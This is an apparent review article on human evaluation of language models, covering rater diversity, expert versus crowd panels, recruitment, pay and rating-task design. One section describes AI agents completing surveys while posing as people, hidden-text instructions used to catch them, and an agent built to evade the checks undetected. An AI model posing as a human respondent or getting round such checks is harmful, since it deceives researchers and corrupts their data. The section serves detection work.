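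Before the conversations, the raters scored how important various qualities in a model were to them, out of 100. They broadly agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores between 86 and 89. Scores for whether a model should reflect the rater's own values averaged 54 and varied much more.

The models' ranking depended on where the raters were. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among raters in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of this movement is noise, because random samples of 100 people produced no clear favourite among the top ten models.

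The topic of conversation also affected the ranking. A model called Zephyr did well on controversial subjects but not in open conversation, while Claude 2 did the opposite. People chose their own topics, and older raters asked more about elections and travel than younger ones. A difference between groups may therefore come from the topics they chose rather than from their preferences. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by analysing people who had completed equal numbers of each type of conversation, but two people discussing controversial subjects can still choose quite different ones.

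No model suited everyone. In the American sample, the most popular model received the top score about 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% by chance. The raters all spoke English and were disproportionately White, Western and educated. The models had instructions to keep their answers to 50 words, so the results may not apply to the long answers that chatbots often give.

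*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of different topics by drawing everyone's prompts from one list of 60 everyday requests, such as one for help with a blog headline. It surveyed 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched the country's adults by age, gender, education and region, and people could read the prompts in a main language of their country. Each person saw 20 prompts and chose one of four answers for each.

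Three of the answers differed in the values they expressed. In the paper's example of a user struggling with a loss, one answer might offer the support of faith and another might say that healing takes time. Most prompts tested one of two contrasts from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study: traditional versus secular values, or an emphasis on security versus an emphasis on self-expression. For each contrast, two answers represented the extremes and one was balanced. The fourth was a language model's default answer, which the main analysis left out. A traditional choice scored 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular one 1, and each person's score was the average. The other contrast was scored the same way, with security at 0 and self-expression at 1.

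People's scores varied widely within every country but differed little between the five countries, even though the two contrasts do separate countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the everyday prompts explain the difference. The survey's questions cover God, abortion and national pride, and a request for a blog headline is less likely to reveal national differences. A general survey of values may therefore be a poor guide to how people in a country will rate a chatbot.

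Part of the variation within countries could be noise. Each person's score on a contrast came from about seven choices, or fewer when they picked the default answer. Someone choosing at random on five prompts would have a 42% chance of scoring 0.3 or less, or 0.7 or more. Random choices would also make the countries look more alike. The survey is good evidence that national averages were close on these prompts, but it may exaggerate how much individuals differ in their values.

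The same study had 21 models answer the prompts in English and reports that their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. This figure is the share of people who scored at least as high on each of the two contrasts as the lowest model score on that contrast, not how often people would have chosen the models' answers. The other 59% leaned further towards tradition or security, on at least one contrast, than any of the models did.

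GPT-4o placed the models' answers on the scale, and its placements matched the researchers' labels in 80% to 91% of test cases. Some models gave more traditional and security-minded answers in Hindi, so the result for English doesn't hold in every language. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, which are now old. But the finding shows a weakness in any evaluation that compares only models' default answers, because raters can't choose a traditional answer if no model gives one.

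### Predicting one person's ratings

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly how much a rater's background explains their ratings. In the study, 100 people in the United States scored the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A language model wrote the prompts at graded levels of harm, and the researchers selected mostly borderline ones. They recorded 10 demographic traits for each rater, such as age, race and politics, and 21 psychological measures, which they condensed into three broad factors. Then they tested how well different kinds of information predicted the scores.

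The last column of the table converts the results into points, assuming the scores have a standard deviation of 30. Someone who always guessed the average would then typically be about 30 points off.

| Information used | Variation explained | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 30.0 points |
| Raters' traits | 2.3% | 29.6 points |
| Raters' traits and combinations of traits | 6.9% | 29.0 points |
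| Features of the prompt, such as whether it involves harm to a child | 27.3% | 25.6 points |

People who had experienced more toxic behaviour online, or who used social media more often, gave higher harm scores. Men, liberals and more educated people gave lower scores. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation added too little to be included in the model that considered each trait separately. Some traits had a stronger effect in combination. For example, political differences in scores were larger among people with more experience of online toxicity.

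Even the 6.9% is probably too high. The model with combinations used 24 predictors to describe 100 people. On average, 24 meaningless predictors would account for about a quarter of the differences between 100 people's average scores by chance. The models of traits also had a term for each prompt but none for each rater. They therefore treated one person's 150 scores as if they came from 150 people, which makes the effects of traits look more certain than they are.

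Raters' traits could not have explained most of the variation in this dataset, because the prompts ranged from harmless to clearly dangerous and people of every background noticed the difference. Some of the remaining variation was unpredictable, since the same rater sometimes gave very different scores to equivalent prompts. The low percentage of variation explained by traits therefore doesn't prove that background is unimportant, but it does show that knowing a person's demographics tells a developer very little about how that person will score a prompt.

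This is the main objection to using demographic labels. Critics add that the labels invite stereotyping, because people can easily mistake a group's average for the opinion of each member, an error statisticians call the ecological fallacy. In the lynching conversation, a developer who assumed that every Black rater found the reply unsafe, and that no White rater did, would be wrong about 16 of the 48 people. The researchers picked this example for its large gap. Davani and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Salminen and colleagues, in which people's interpretation of online hate varied by country but more by individual.

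Defenders of research on raters' backgrounds reply that values, experience and combined identities explain more than single demographic labels do. The evidence for experience is fairly good, since exposure to online toxicity was one of the strongest predictors in PluriHarms, while race dropped out as a predictor. Combined identities look promising in DICES and PluriHarms, but the groups are small and some of the gains may be due to chance.

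The evidence that ratings vary with raters' moral values is weaker than one might expect. Davani and colleagues grouped raters into six clusters by their answers to the moral questionnaire, then compared agreement within each cluster to agreement with outsiders. Members of one cluster clearly agreed with each other more than with outsiders, with a ratio of 1.46. The ratio was 0.75 for another cluster and close to 1 for the other four. The regions were more consistently distinct than the clusters, so in this dataset a rater's region was at least as informative as their moral profile. A more specific questionnaire might predict ratings better, because general support for "loyalty" may have little to do with how someone reads an insult about religion.

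A person's own earlier ratings may be more useful than any label. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's scores for 100 prompts and had it predict their scores for the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 when it saw the panel's average scores instead. People therefore differ consistently across prompts, even though the traits captured little of this difference. The method compares individuals with the average rather than with their demographic groups, and it needs many ratings from each person.

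A difference can also be small on average but large on particular items. Suppose Black raters are 34 percentage points more likely than White raters to call a reply unsafe in one of 20 conversations, and equally likely to do so in the other 19. The average gap is 1.7 points, which a developer might dismiss, but that one conversation could contain the kind of reply that would drive many Black users away. Among Black and White raters of the lynching conversation, race accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings, several times what all the traits together explained in PluriHarms.

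This argument seems right in principle, but researchers have not yet shown how common such items are. In PluriHarms, people's traits had statistically significant but small effects on how they weighed particular kinds of harm. Searching a dataset for its largest gaps would also turn up many that arose by chance. It would be better to predict which items will divide two groups, such as replies that joke about racial violence, and then check the prediction on new conversations. A multilevel model can help by letting the group difference $\beta$ vary between conversations. Homan and colleagues describe this option, but their main models don't use it.

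Group labels are therefore more useful for finding replies that trouble many members of a group than for guessing what one member wants. Davani and colleagues also warn that a group that finds more comments offensive doesn't necessarily need a different moderation policy, and that its labels aren't necessarily more correct.

### Readers who preferred the model's story morals

People may value something from their own culture and still choose an answer with no particular cultural origin. Wu and Piper (2026) studied this in *Lessons Without Borders?* using the morals readers draw from stories. From the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, one reader might conclude that hard work pays off, and another that people with plenty should share.

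The researchers took a plot summary of one novel from each of 14 countries, each with a different main language, and machine-translated every summary into all 14 languages. Three people from each country wrote a moral for each story, which gave 588 morals. GPT-4o and other models wrote morals for the same stories. Readers from the same countries then compared pairs of morals for five of the stories, making more than 2,100 choices.

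The readers strongly preferred morals written for the story they were reading to morals written for a different story. They also slightly preferred morals by people from their own country. But they preferred GPT-4o's morals to the human ones in every condition, including when the human moral fitted the story and came from their own country.

Culture also had only a small effect on what people wrote. Wu and Piper measured how similar the morals were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. Two people's morals for the same story scored 0.42 on average when they wrote in different languages, and 0.011 higher when they wrote in the same language. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The study had one novel per country and three writers for each version of a story, so it could easily miss subtle differences.

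Readers may have preferred the model's morals to the crowdworkers' because the writing was more polished, so the preference doesn't show that GPT-4o understood the readers' cultures better. The researchers also replaced about 12% of the human morals because they resembled AI-written ones too closely. This was a sensible precaution against cheating, but it may have removed some human-written morals that readers would have liked.

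The morals GPT-4o wrote for stories were much more alike across languages than those written by people. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in its morals in 12 of the 14 languages. The model also favoured widely shared values such as security and kindness, while human writers more often expressed ideas that didn't fit a standard list of values. The pairwise comparisons couldn't have revealed this sameness, because a reader in Brazil saw morals only in Portuguese and couldn't tell that GPT-4o's were nearly the same in Polish and Japanese. The readers' choices are valid evidence of which moral they liked better, but an evaluator who also wants a model to preserve cultural variety has to compare its answers across languages.

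## Who should the raters be?

Ratings from different countries and demographic groups are often similar on average, but ratings from experts and crowdworkers can be almost unrelated. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, studied SummEval, a public dataset in which 16 automatic systems summarised the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had an AI judge score them too, then measured how closely the sets of scores rose and fell together. In the table, 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Each range spans the results for the four qualities.

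| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| AI judge and expert panel | 0.43 to 0.61 |
| AI judge and crowd panel | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Expert panel and crowd panel | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| One expert and the other experts | 0.60 to 0.93 |
| One crowdworker and the other crowdworkers | 0.61 to 0.63 |

An evaluator would think the judge was fairly good if they had only the experts' ratings, but worthless if they had only the crowd's. A more capable judge didn't solve the problem. Narayanan tried six models from one family, and the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest, while the correlation with the crowd stayed below 0.06.

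Measuring reliability wouldn't have exposed the problem, because both panels were reliable. For coherence, the reliability of the average score was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd, out of a possible 1. Narayanan therefore calculated how much of the variation in a panel's scores came from differences between the 16 systems:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between the systems' average scores}}{\text{total variation in the scores}}$$

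SummEval is meant for comparing systems, so a useful panel should score some systems higher than others. Even with random scores, differences between the 16 systems would account for about 0.009 of the variance, because their averages would differ slightly by chance. The share was between 0.18 and 0.34 for the experts, but between 0.006 and 0.012 for the crowd. The crowd's ratings were therefore no better than chance at separating the systems and were no use for ranking them.

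This diagnostic can mislead in both directions. A good panel will have a low share if the systems are equally good. A panel that simply liked long summaries would have a high share, because some systems write much longer summaries than others.

Narayanan doesn't identify why the panels differed. Both received the same instructions, but the experts rated everything twice and could see each other's first scores during the second round. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.41 in the first round, slightly below the crowdworkers' 0.49, and rose to 0.71 in the second. The crowdworkers' agreement is also puzzling. Differences between systems and between articles account for less than a fifth of the variation in their average scores, so they mostly agreed about individual summaries, in ways that neither the experts nor the judge shared. Accidentally matching the crowd's ratings to the wrong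 summaries of each article would produce much the same data, and the checks Narayanan describes wouldn't reveal the error.

The study is therefore good evidence that these two sets of ratings aren't interchangeable, but poor evidence about crowdworkers in general, and Narayanan warns against concluding that they rate badly. It also covers only one dataset. None of the other 12 that Narayanan examined allowed the full comparison, often because the publishers hadn't kept separate ratings from two panels. The problem extends beyond summaries. Freitag and colleagues reported in 2021 that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked translation systems quite differently.

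### Whose judgement matters

An evaluator should specify whose judgement matters before recruiting raters. For example, if a hospital is evaluating a chatbot that tells patients how to care for themselves after an operation, pharmacists should check the doses, because few patients know whether they are correct. Patients should rate whether the tone is respectful. The relatives who will change the dressings may never use the chatbot, so a panel of users alone would miss their view of whether its advice gives them too much work.

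Experts often stand in for people who are harder to recruit. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tests how safely models answer questions from children aged 7 to 11. A child psychologist and a second reviewer with training in psychology examined the questions and the scoring criteria, and an AI judge scored the answers. Adult expertise is essential for part of this, because a child might not notice that an answer is dangerous. Among 65 answers to questions where a parent or relative might be the one causing harm, about a quarter told the child to turn to a parent or family member without making sure that this person was safe. But another criterion is whether the wording suits children of that age, and for harmless questions researchers could ask children about that, with their parents' consent.

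People from an affected community sometimes judge much as outsiders do. Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, had 321 people judge how distressed Reddit users were from their posts in six forums, including ones for veterans, fathers and non-binary people. Raters who shared the forum's identity were slightly more likely than outsiders to agree with the community's overall label, with an odds ratio of 1.18. If outsiders agreed with it 60% of the time, insiders would agree about 64% of the time.

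The insiders also knew which forum a post came from, and the outsiders didn't, so differences between the groups could be due to identity or context. Most insiders weren't members of the community either. Only 35% used the forum even occasionally, and the rest spent five to ten minutes browsing it first. An evaluator who wants the judgement of people who use a veterans' forum should recruit them there, because most people on a platform's list of veterans don't use the forum.

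### From a population to a sample

The next step is to list the traits along which ratings are likely to differ, with a reason for each. For the hospital, these might include the patient's first language, because a translation can sound rude, and whether the patient lives alone, because some advice assumes a helper. Relevant experience belongs on the list as well as demographics, because in PluriHarms it predicted ratings better than race did.

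The list of characteristics has to be short. Four age groups, three levels of education, five regions and two genders already make 120 combinations, more than the number of people on many panels. The evaluator can recruit enough people of each age and from each region without filling every combination, but will then learn little about, for example, older men without degrees in the north.

Small groups need more raters than their share of the population would give them. If 5% of the hospital's patients read its advice in Polish, a random sample of 200 patients will contain about ten of them, too few to show whether the Polish version has a problem. The hospital could instead recruit 50 Polish readers and 150 others and report the two groups separately. For an overall average, it would weight each Polish reader by 0.2 and everyone else by 1.27, which restores the true proportions but makes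 the average somewhat less precise.

Pollsters routinely use this kind of weighting, as Rethink Priorities did in a 2023 poll of 2,444 American adults about the risks of AI. Weighting only corrects for measured traits. If the Polish readers who volunteer are mostly people with good English, reweighting their answers won't reveal what the others think.

### Where to find them

Crowdsourcing platforms are the quickest source of raters. Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026), in *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, used Yahoo! Crowdsourcing in Japan to collect opinions about people who had written emails in Japanese. They received 2,070 submissions and kept 1,536. Most of the rejected submissions were for emails that had received more than the planned five ratings, which suggested duplicates.

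In one study, only native speakers of Japanese could rate emails written by learners. On a five-point scale, they rated the emails 1.11 points lower for fluency than versions rewritten by native speakers. They also rated the learners 0.57 points lower for intelligence, competence and education. Native speakers are good judges of fluency, but learners also read emails in Japan and may not think a clumsy sentence makes its writer less intelligent. Crowdsourcing also misses people without the time or interest for online piecework.

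A nationally representative panel, like the 3,000-person panels in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, covers more of the public and suits a general-purpose chatbot. However, a group that makes up 1% of the population would contribute only about 30 people to a panel of that size, and many panel members would never use a more specialised product.

Community recruitment can reach people the other two methods miss. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (Küpers, 2026) describes a plan to test translation into Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two forms of Oshiwambo, which more than a million people speak in Namibia and Angola. Two independent translators will write the reference translations. About 40 volunteer speakers connected with a Namibian AI project will review those translations and rate 50 items.

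Volunteers of this kind know the language but may be unusually keen on the project, and they probably know more about AI than most speakers. The translators are based in Namibia, although Angola has about a million Oshikwanyama speakers. Open invitations can instead attract fraudulent responses. *Battling the Bots and Defending Against Fraudulent Responses* (2026) reports on a web survey of people with Long COVID in which only 17% of responses in the first round and 49% in the second could be kept, because others were suspected to be fraudulent or were unfinished.

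Expert panels can also miss some kinds of expert. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the better-paid AI training work attracts professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. A panel of lawyers recruited from this workforce may include few with busy practices.

### Did the rater do the rating?

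Careful recruitment achieves little if the raters hand the work to a language model. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for doing this. One contractor told Cox that people use AI "all the time" and lose their jobs over it just as often. Another admitted using it and shared a termination letter that questioned the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, said it removes people from a project after confirming they have used AI. The projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document, but the article doesn't give the number of dismissals, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

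How much harm AI assistance does depends on the target. It can make raters more accurate when they check facts, as search results and quotations seem to have done for Jain and colleagues' raters. But when human judgement is the target, a model's opinion can't replace the rater's. The error is especially hard to spot when the evaluator is using human ratings to check an AI judge. If some of those ratings came from a model similar to the judge, some of the judge's apparent agreement with people will be agreement with that model.

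Most evidence on how often crowdworkers use AI to write their answers comes from questionnaires with written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed some that AI had written. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in the survey itself.

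For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran a questionnaire about drones in the summer of 2025 and flagged participants who repeatedly pasted in text from elsewhere or admitted to using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. They flagged nobody in a Prolific group that was asked not to use AI, but each group had 50 people, so the difference was four people and could be chance. Amazon later announced that it would permanently close Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026 (TechSpot, *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after more than 20 years*, 2026).

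A participant can also have an AI agent operate the web browser and complete the entire survey. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests for detecting such agents on seven platforms. They also surveyed 211 people in person to see how often humans failed the tests. The table shows how many respondents failed at least one of the five tests that worked best.

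| Where the respondents came from | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

The figure for Prolific isn't clearly different from the one for people surveyed in person. The tests may miss people who use a chatbot to help with their own answers, which could be one reason Xu and Malkin's figure for Mechanical Turk was twice as high.

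Suspected AI responses can also change a study's conclusions. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. Before they were removed, people on Mechanical Turk seemed to approve of the practice much more than people surveyed in person. After they were removed, the remaining gap could have been due to chance.

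### How the checks fail

Attention questions, such as an instruction to choose "disagree" on a particular line, catch people who click without reading, but they are a poor test for AI because a language model follows the instruction. None of Zhang and colleagues' five best tests is an ordinary attention question. Comprehension questions may still be worth including. In Xu and Malkin's study, 67% of suspected AI users answered a comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of everyone else. The suspected users may have used AI for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly.

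Software can read page elements that are hidden from people. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025) used white text on a white background to tell the reader to mention that their favourite ice cream was hazelnut, and excluded anyone who did. Two of Zhang and colleagues' best tests use hidden instructions like this.

A 2025 review, *Imposters, Bots, and Other Threats to Data Integrity in Online Research*, instead lists hidden questions among the methods that no longer work. The two results are compatible because the review describes an older trick, an invisible box that catches simple bots because they fill in every box on the page. Better bots can learn to leave it empty. A hidden instruction relies on an agent's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads. It still fails if the rater sends a chatbot a screenshot, since the hidden text won't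 appear in the image.

Someone who knows the tests can build an agent to pass them. One agent, designed with full knowledge of Zhang and colleagues' survey, was never caught. The researchers are reassured that the agent took 22.5 minutes and cost \$6.23 to run, while the survey paid only \$1. But an expert panel paying \$45 an hour would pay about \$17 for 22.5 minutes of work, so someone running such an agent there could make a profit.

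Watching how people type was the most effective test in that study. Blocking copy and paste worked less well when Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk. At least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless responses, such as answering "yes" to a question that needed an explanation. Speed is a weak clue too. Almost two-thirds of the researchers who had noticed AI use in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey said unusually fast work was a sign of it, but Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for other participants.

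Manual review depends on how well the reviewer can recognise AI writing. The reviewers in Cox's article look for repeated words, characteristic punctuation and very quick work. They are told to judge the overall pattern and not to explain their suspicions to the rater, who might then hide the signs better. When two researchers in Xu and Malkin's study read the answers, they passed 11 participants who had been flagged on other evidence and suspected 6 who hadn't, and nobody knows which of these 17 used AI.

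The same instructions forbid reviewers to use automatic AI detectors, and the evidence supports that rule. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that detectors did well on answers that AI had written from scratch, but little better than chance when an agent imitated one person throughout a survey. When set to wrongly flag 5% of genuine respondents, the best existing detectors caught 12% of these agents. Among 1,000 respondents including 100 agents, they would catch 12 agents and wrongly accuse 45 people. A new method that compares all of a respondent's answers would catch about 28 agents, with the same 45 false accusations.

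Such errors make it unfair to punish raters on suspicion alone. Of the 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had noticed AI use, 17 rejected workers' submissions and 7 withheld payment. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, so they could exclude doubtful answers without withholding payment from people who might have been honest.

Many of these methods need written text, which a rater who only clicks on the better of two answers doesn't produce. Asking for a one-sentence reason gives reviewers something to examine. A human who passes every AI test can still give bad ratings. One contractor told Cox that they choose at random or pick the worst answer to sabotage the models. Including a few pairs in which one answer is obviously better could expose a rater like this. Removing everyone who disagrees with the majority would also remove honest raters with unusual views.

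### Pay and working conditions

Pay varies widely. Aquilina and colleagues paid \$10 an hour for reading posts about distress, and SummEval's crowdworkers earned about \$12. On December 4, 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, published by the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, listed typical advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance from \$24 an hour on one platform to \$300 on another. Low pay is unfair, and it can also distort the panel because people with better options will leave.

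Good hourly pay doesn't guarantee good conditions. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026) describes a writer called Katya who signed up with Mercor after seeing an advertisement for work at \$45 an hour. She had to install monitoring software, and nobody told her whose model she was training. Her first project stopped after two days, and the company later cancelled it. The next offer came on a Sunday evening, with a training call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She was afraid of losing this work too, so she kept going until she had to sleep.

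That second job was to rate chatbot conversations, many of which seemed to involve people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. Katya had to judge, among other things, whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate. Her fatigue could make such ratings less consistent. Even when rested, she could only report how the tone struck her, which may differ from how it struck the learners.

The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) describes data workers in the United States who face time pressure, inadequate training and unclear standards for judging their work. A union has an interest in publicising bad conditions, but these complaints also matter to evaluators, because people who don't understand the standards, or have no time to apply them, can't rate well. None of these accounts measures how much better conditions would improve the ratings.

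Some of the material is disturbing. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP news report, opens with people who sort and annotate material to teach a model to write autopsy reports. The union's report says that data workers lack mental health protections. In safety evaluations, the people best placed to judge an insult are often those it targets. Recruiting more Black raters for replies like the one about lynching improves the evidence, but also requires more Black people to read them.

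Evaluators can warn people about upsetting material before they sign up, limit how much of it anyone reads in a day, and let raters skip an item or stop without losing pay. But if the people who find a reply most upsetting skip it, the remaining ratings will make it look milder than it is. Evaluators should record who skipped each item and report how many did alongside the ratings.

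## How should the rating task be set up?

The same panel can give different results if the evaluator changes the question, the scale or the number of answers on the screen. Much of the evidence about these choices comes from machine translation, where researchers have been comparing rating methods the longest. WMT, now the Conference on Machine Translation, has held a regular contest between translation systems since 2006, and people rate the entries. Most entrants now use language models.

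### Three ways to rate a translation

Suppose a German leaflet warns patients not to take a tablet on an empty stomach, and a system translates the warning as "Take this tablet on an empty stomach." The English is fluent but reverses the advice.

In direct assessment (DA), the rater compares a translation with its source and scores it from 0 to 100. If the translation leaves out a "not", a rater who notices might give it 5, and one who skims might give it 90. The evaluator sees only the two scores and can't tell why they differ.

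In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the rater marks each error, grades it as minor or major, and assigns it a category such as mistranslation or grammar. A formula, rather than the rater, then calculates the overall score by adding up penalties, for example 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. The evaluator can see what went wrong but has to trust the weights. With these weights, five clumsy phrases carry the same total penalty as one reversed medical warning.

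Error Span Annotation (ESA) combines the two methods. The rater marks the errors and grades their severity, without categorising them, and then gives a score from 0 to 100. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, expect these scores to be more robust than DA scores because raters have just looked at the errors they marked. A rater can also score the reversed warning far lower than the clumsy phrases. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes RATE, a more detailed method with five levels of severity and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

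In 2021, Freitag and colleagues compared crowdworkers with professional translators who used MQM. The professionals rated leading systems from WMT's 2020 contest with the whole document in view, and they ranked human translations clearly ahead of machine ones. They had more skill as well as a more detailed method, so comparing the two groups' rankings can't separate the effect of having raters mark errors from the effect of expertise.

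### The question and its definitions

Even a simple question can be ambiguous. Elangovan and colleagues borrow the example "Is there a dog in this image?" from Pradhan and colleagues. A rater might wonder whether a toy dog counts, or a dog half out of the frame. Pradhan and colleagues suggest having one group of workers look for ambiguous items before the real rating starts. The evaluator then labels a few of these and adds them to the rating instructions as examples.

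A definition can also cover too many qualities at once. Kroll and Kraus (2024), in *Optimizing the role of human evaluation in LLM-based spoken document summarization systems*, describe how employees of an American technology company rated summaries of business meetings. They told raters that a well-organised summary doesn't repeat or contradict itself, is short enough to scan, and presents coherent themes in chronological order. Raters gave a single score from 1 to 5 for all of these qualities. If a short, orderly summary contradicts itself, one rater might give it a 2 and another a 4, and the evaluator won't know which part of the definition each had in mind. Separate yes-or-no questions would avoid this, though raters would have more questions to answer.

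Detailed definitions suit prescriptive tasks better than descriptive ones, in which raters should report their own view.

### The scale

People often change their scores even when the question is clear. Elangovan and colleagues cite a study of recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when re-rating the same item after a short interval. Ratings near the middle of a scale tend to change more than extreme ones. Kroll and Kraus point out that raters also start from different baselines.

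Describing the points on the scale seems to help. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested a revised version of ESA on translations from English into Japanese. The older guidelines described only four points between 0 and 100. The new version allows only multiples of 5 and groups them into five bands, described partly by how much work the translation needs. For instance, a score from 45 to 60 means the translation is usable only after substantial revision. The new version also has a more detailed tutorial.

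Zouhar and colleagues changed the instructions, scale and tutorial for rating translations. When two raters scored the same translation, their scores differed by 13.4 points on average with the new version and 15.9 with the old one. Raters also marked more errors, 3.5 per segment (usually a paragraph) instead of 2.8, and took 11% longer, but they were hardly better at repeating their own scores. The stability of the system ranking was almost identical, at 0.962 for the new version and 0.964 for the old, although Zouhar and colleagues report that it improved. Because they changed the instructions, scale and tutorial together, any of the three could have brought the raters' scores closer.

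### One answer or several at once

In a second experiment, Zouhar and colleagues showed professional translators one to four translations of the same text at a time. The raters still marked the errors in each translation and gave each its own score. The researchers call this contrastive ESA.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Average gap between two raters' scores | Average gap when one rater repeats a score | Errors marked per segment |
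|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing raters three translations at once, which cut the time per segment by 31% and brought different raters' scores closer together. A time saving is plausible because the rater reads the source once for all three. However, raters also marked about a fifth fewer errors per segment than with one translation, so part of the time saved may come from less thorough checking. Compared with seeing one translation, raters were no better at repeating their own scores when they saw three, and clearly worse when they saw two.

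The format also changed the scores. The human translation averaged 75.5 when raters saw one translation at a time, which put it fifth out of ten. When they saw three at once, it averaged 81.3 and came third. An evaluator therefore shouldn't compare scores from different formats.

A translation scored about half a point lower on average when it appeared beside stronger ones. This difference is small compared with most gaps between systems, but the top two systems were only 0.6 points apart when raters saw three translations. Choosing at random which translations appear together stops the effect from favouring one system.

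Unlike a pairwise comparison, contrastive ESA lets raters give a bad translation a low score even if it is the best on the screen. It also requires more reading. Raters said they could handle a maximum of two to four translations at once, depending on the rater. For long chatbot answers the limit may well be lower.

### "Tie" and "I do not know"

When raters compare two answers, the designer has to decide whether they must pick one. Suppose that 30 people in a panel of 100 prefer Answer A, 20 prefer Answer B and 50 see no real difference. Without a "tie" option, those 50 will split about evenly and A will win by roughly 55 to 45. A panel with 55 firm supporters of A and 45 of B would give the same result. The two panels call for different decisions, because in the first case half the users wouldn't care which model the developer released.

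A single "tie" button doesn't show whether both answers were good or both were bad, so it is better to offer "both good" and "both poor". "I do not know" is different from a tie because it means the rater couldn't judge the answers, for example because they couldn't follow the medical terms. The "maybe" option in the guardrail study was similarly ambiguous, since it could mean that the question was borderline or that the rater was unsure.

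There seems to be little direct evidence on how options such as "tie" change the results of language-model evaluations. Tired raters may use them to avoid thinking. The evaluator can look for this by comparing how often different raters choose "tie" on the same pairs.

### Single replies or whole conversations

A reply can look fine on its own and still contradict something the chatbot wrote earlier. Similarly, a system may translate a technical term one way on the first page and another way on the fourth. WMT therefore shows raters the surrounding document while they score each segment. Zouhar and colleagues report that Knowles and Lo found that context makes scores better calibrated.

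Rating whole conversations is harder when the evaluator wants to compare two models. The user will respond differently to each model after the first reply, so raters end up comparing conversations about different things. One compromise is to give both models the same earlier messages and have raters judge only the next reply, with the history in view. This misses faults that build up over many turns, such as growing flattery, so evaluators who are worried about such faults need complete conversations.

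The choice of unit can also change the ranking. *In the Blind* (2026) describes a set of AI-written translations entered in WMT's 2026 contest as if they were one system, and recalculates the results from the published ratings in two ways. The entry averaged 75.8 and came 13th out of 44 when every segment counted equally, but scored 67.4 and came 20th when ratings were averaged within each document first.

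The entry fell because documents differed greatly in length. Each transcript of spoken dialogue was a single segment, while a software document could contain up to 37. Speech, the entry's weakest subject, therefore made up 20% of its segments but 66% of its documents. Machine translations that people had corrected rose from eighth place to second. If some chatbot conversations have two replies and others have forty, the evaluator faces the same choice between giving each reply equal weight and giving each conversation equal weight.

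### Names, order, practice and fatigue

Raters shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, because a company's description of its model can shape their opinion of it. Hiding the name isn't enough if the same model is always answer "A", so Elangovan and colleagues advise shuffling the answers. An answer can also reveal which model wrote it by mentioning the company's name, and the evaluator should remove such phrases.

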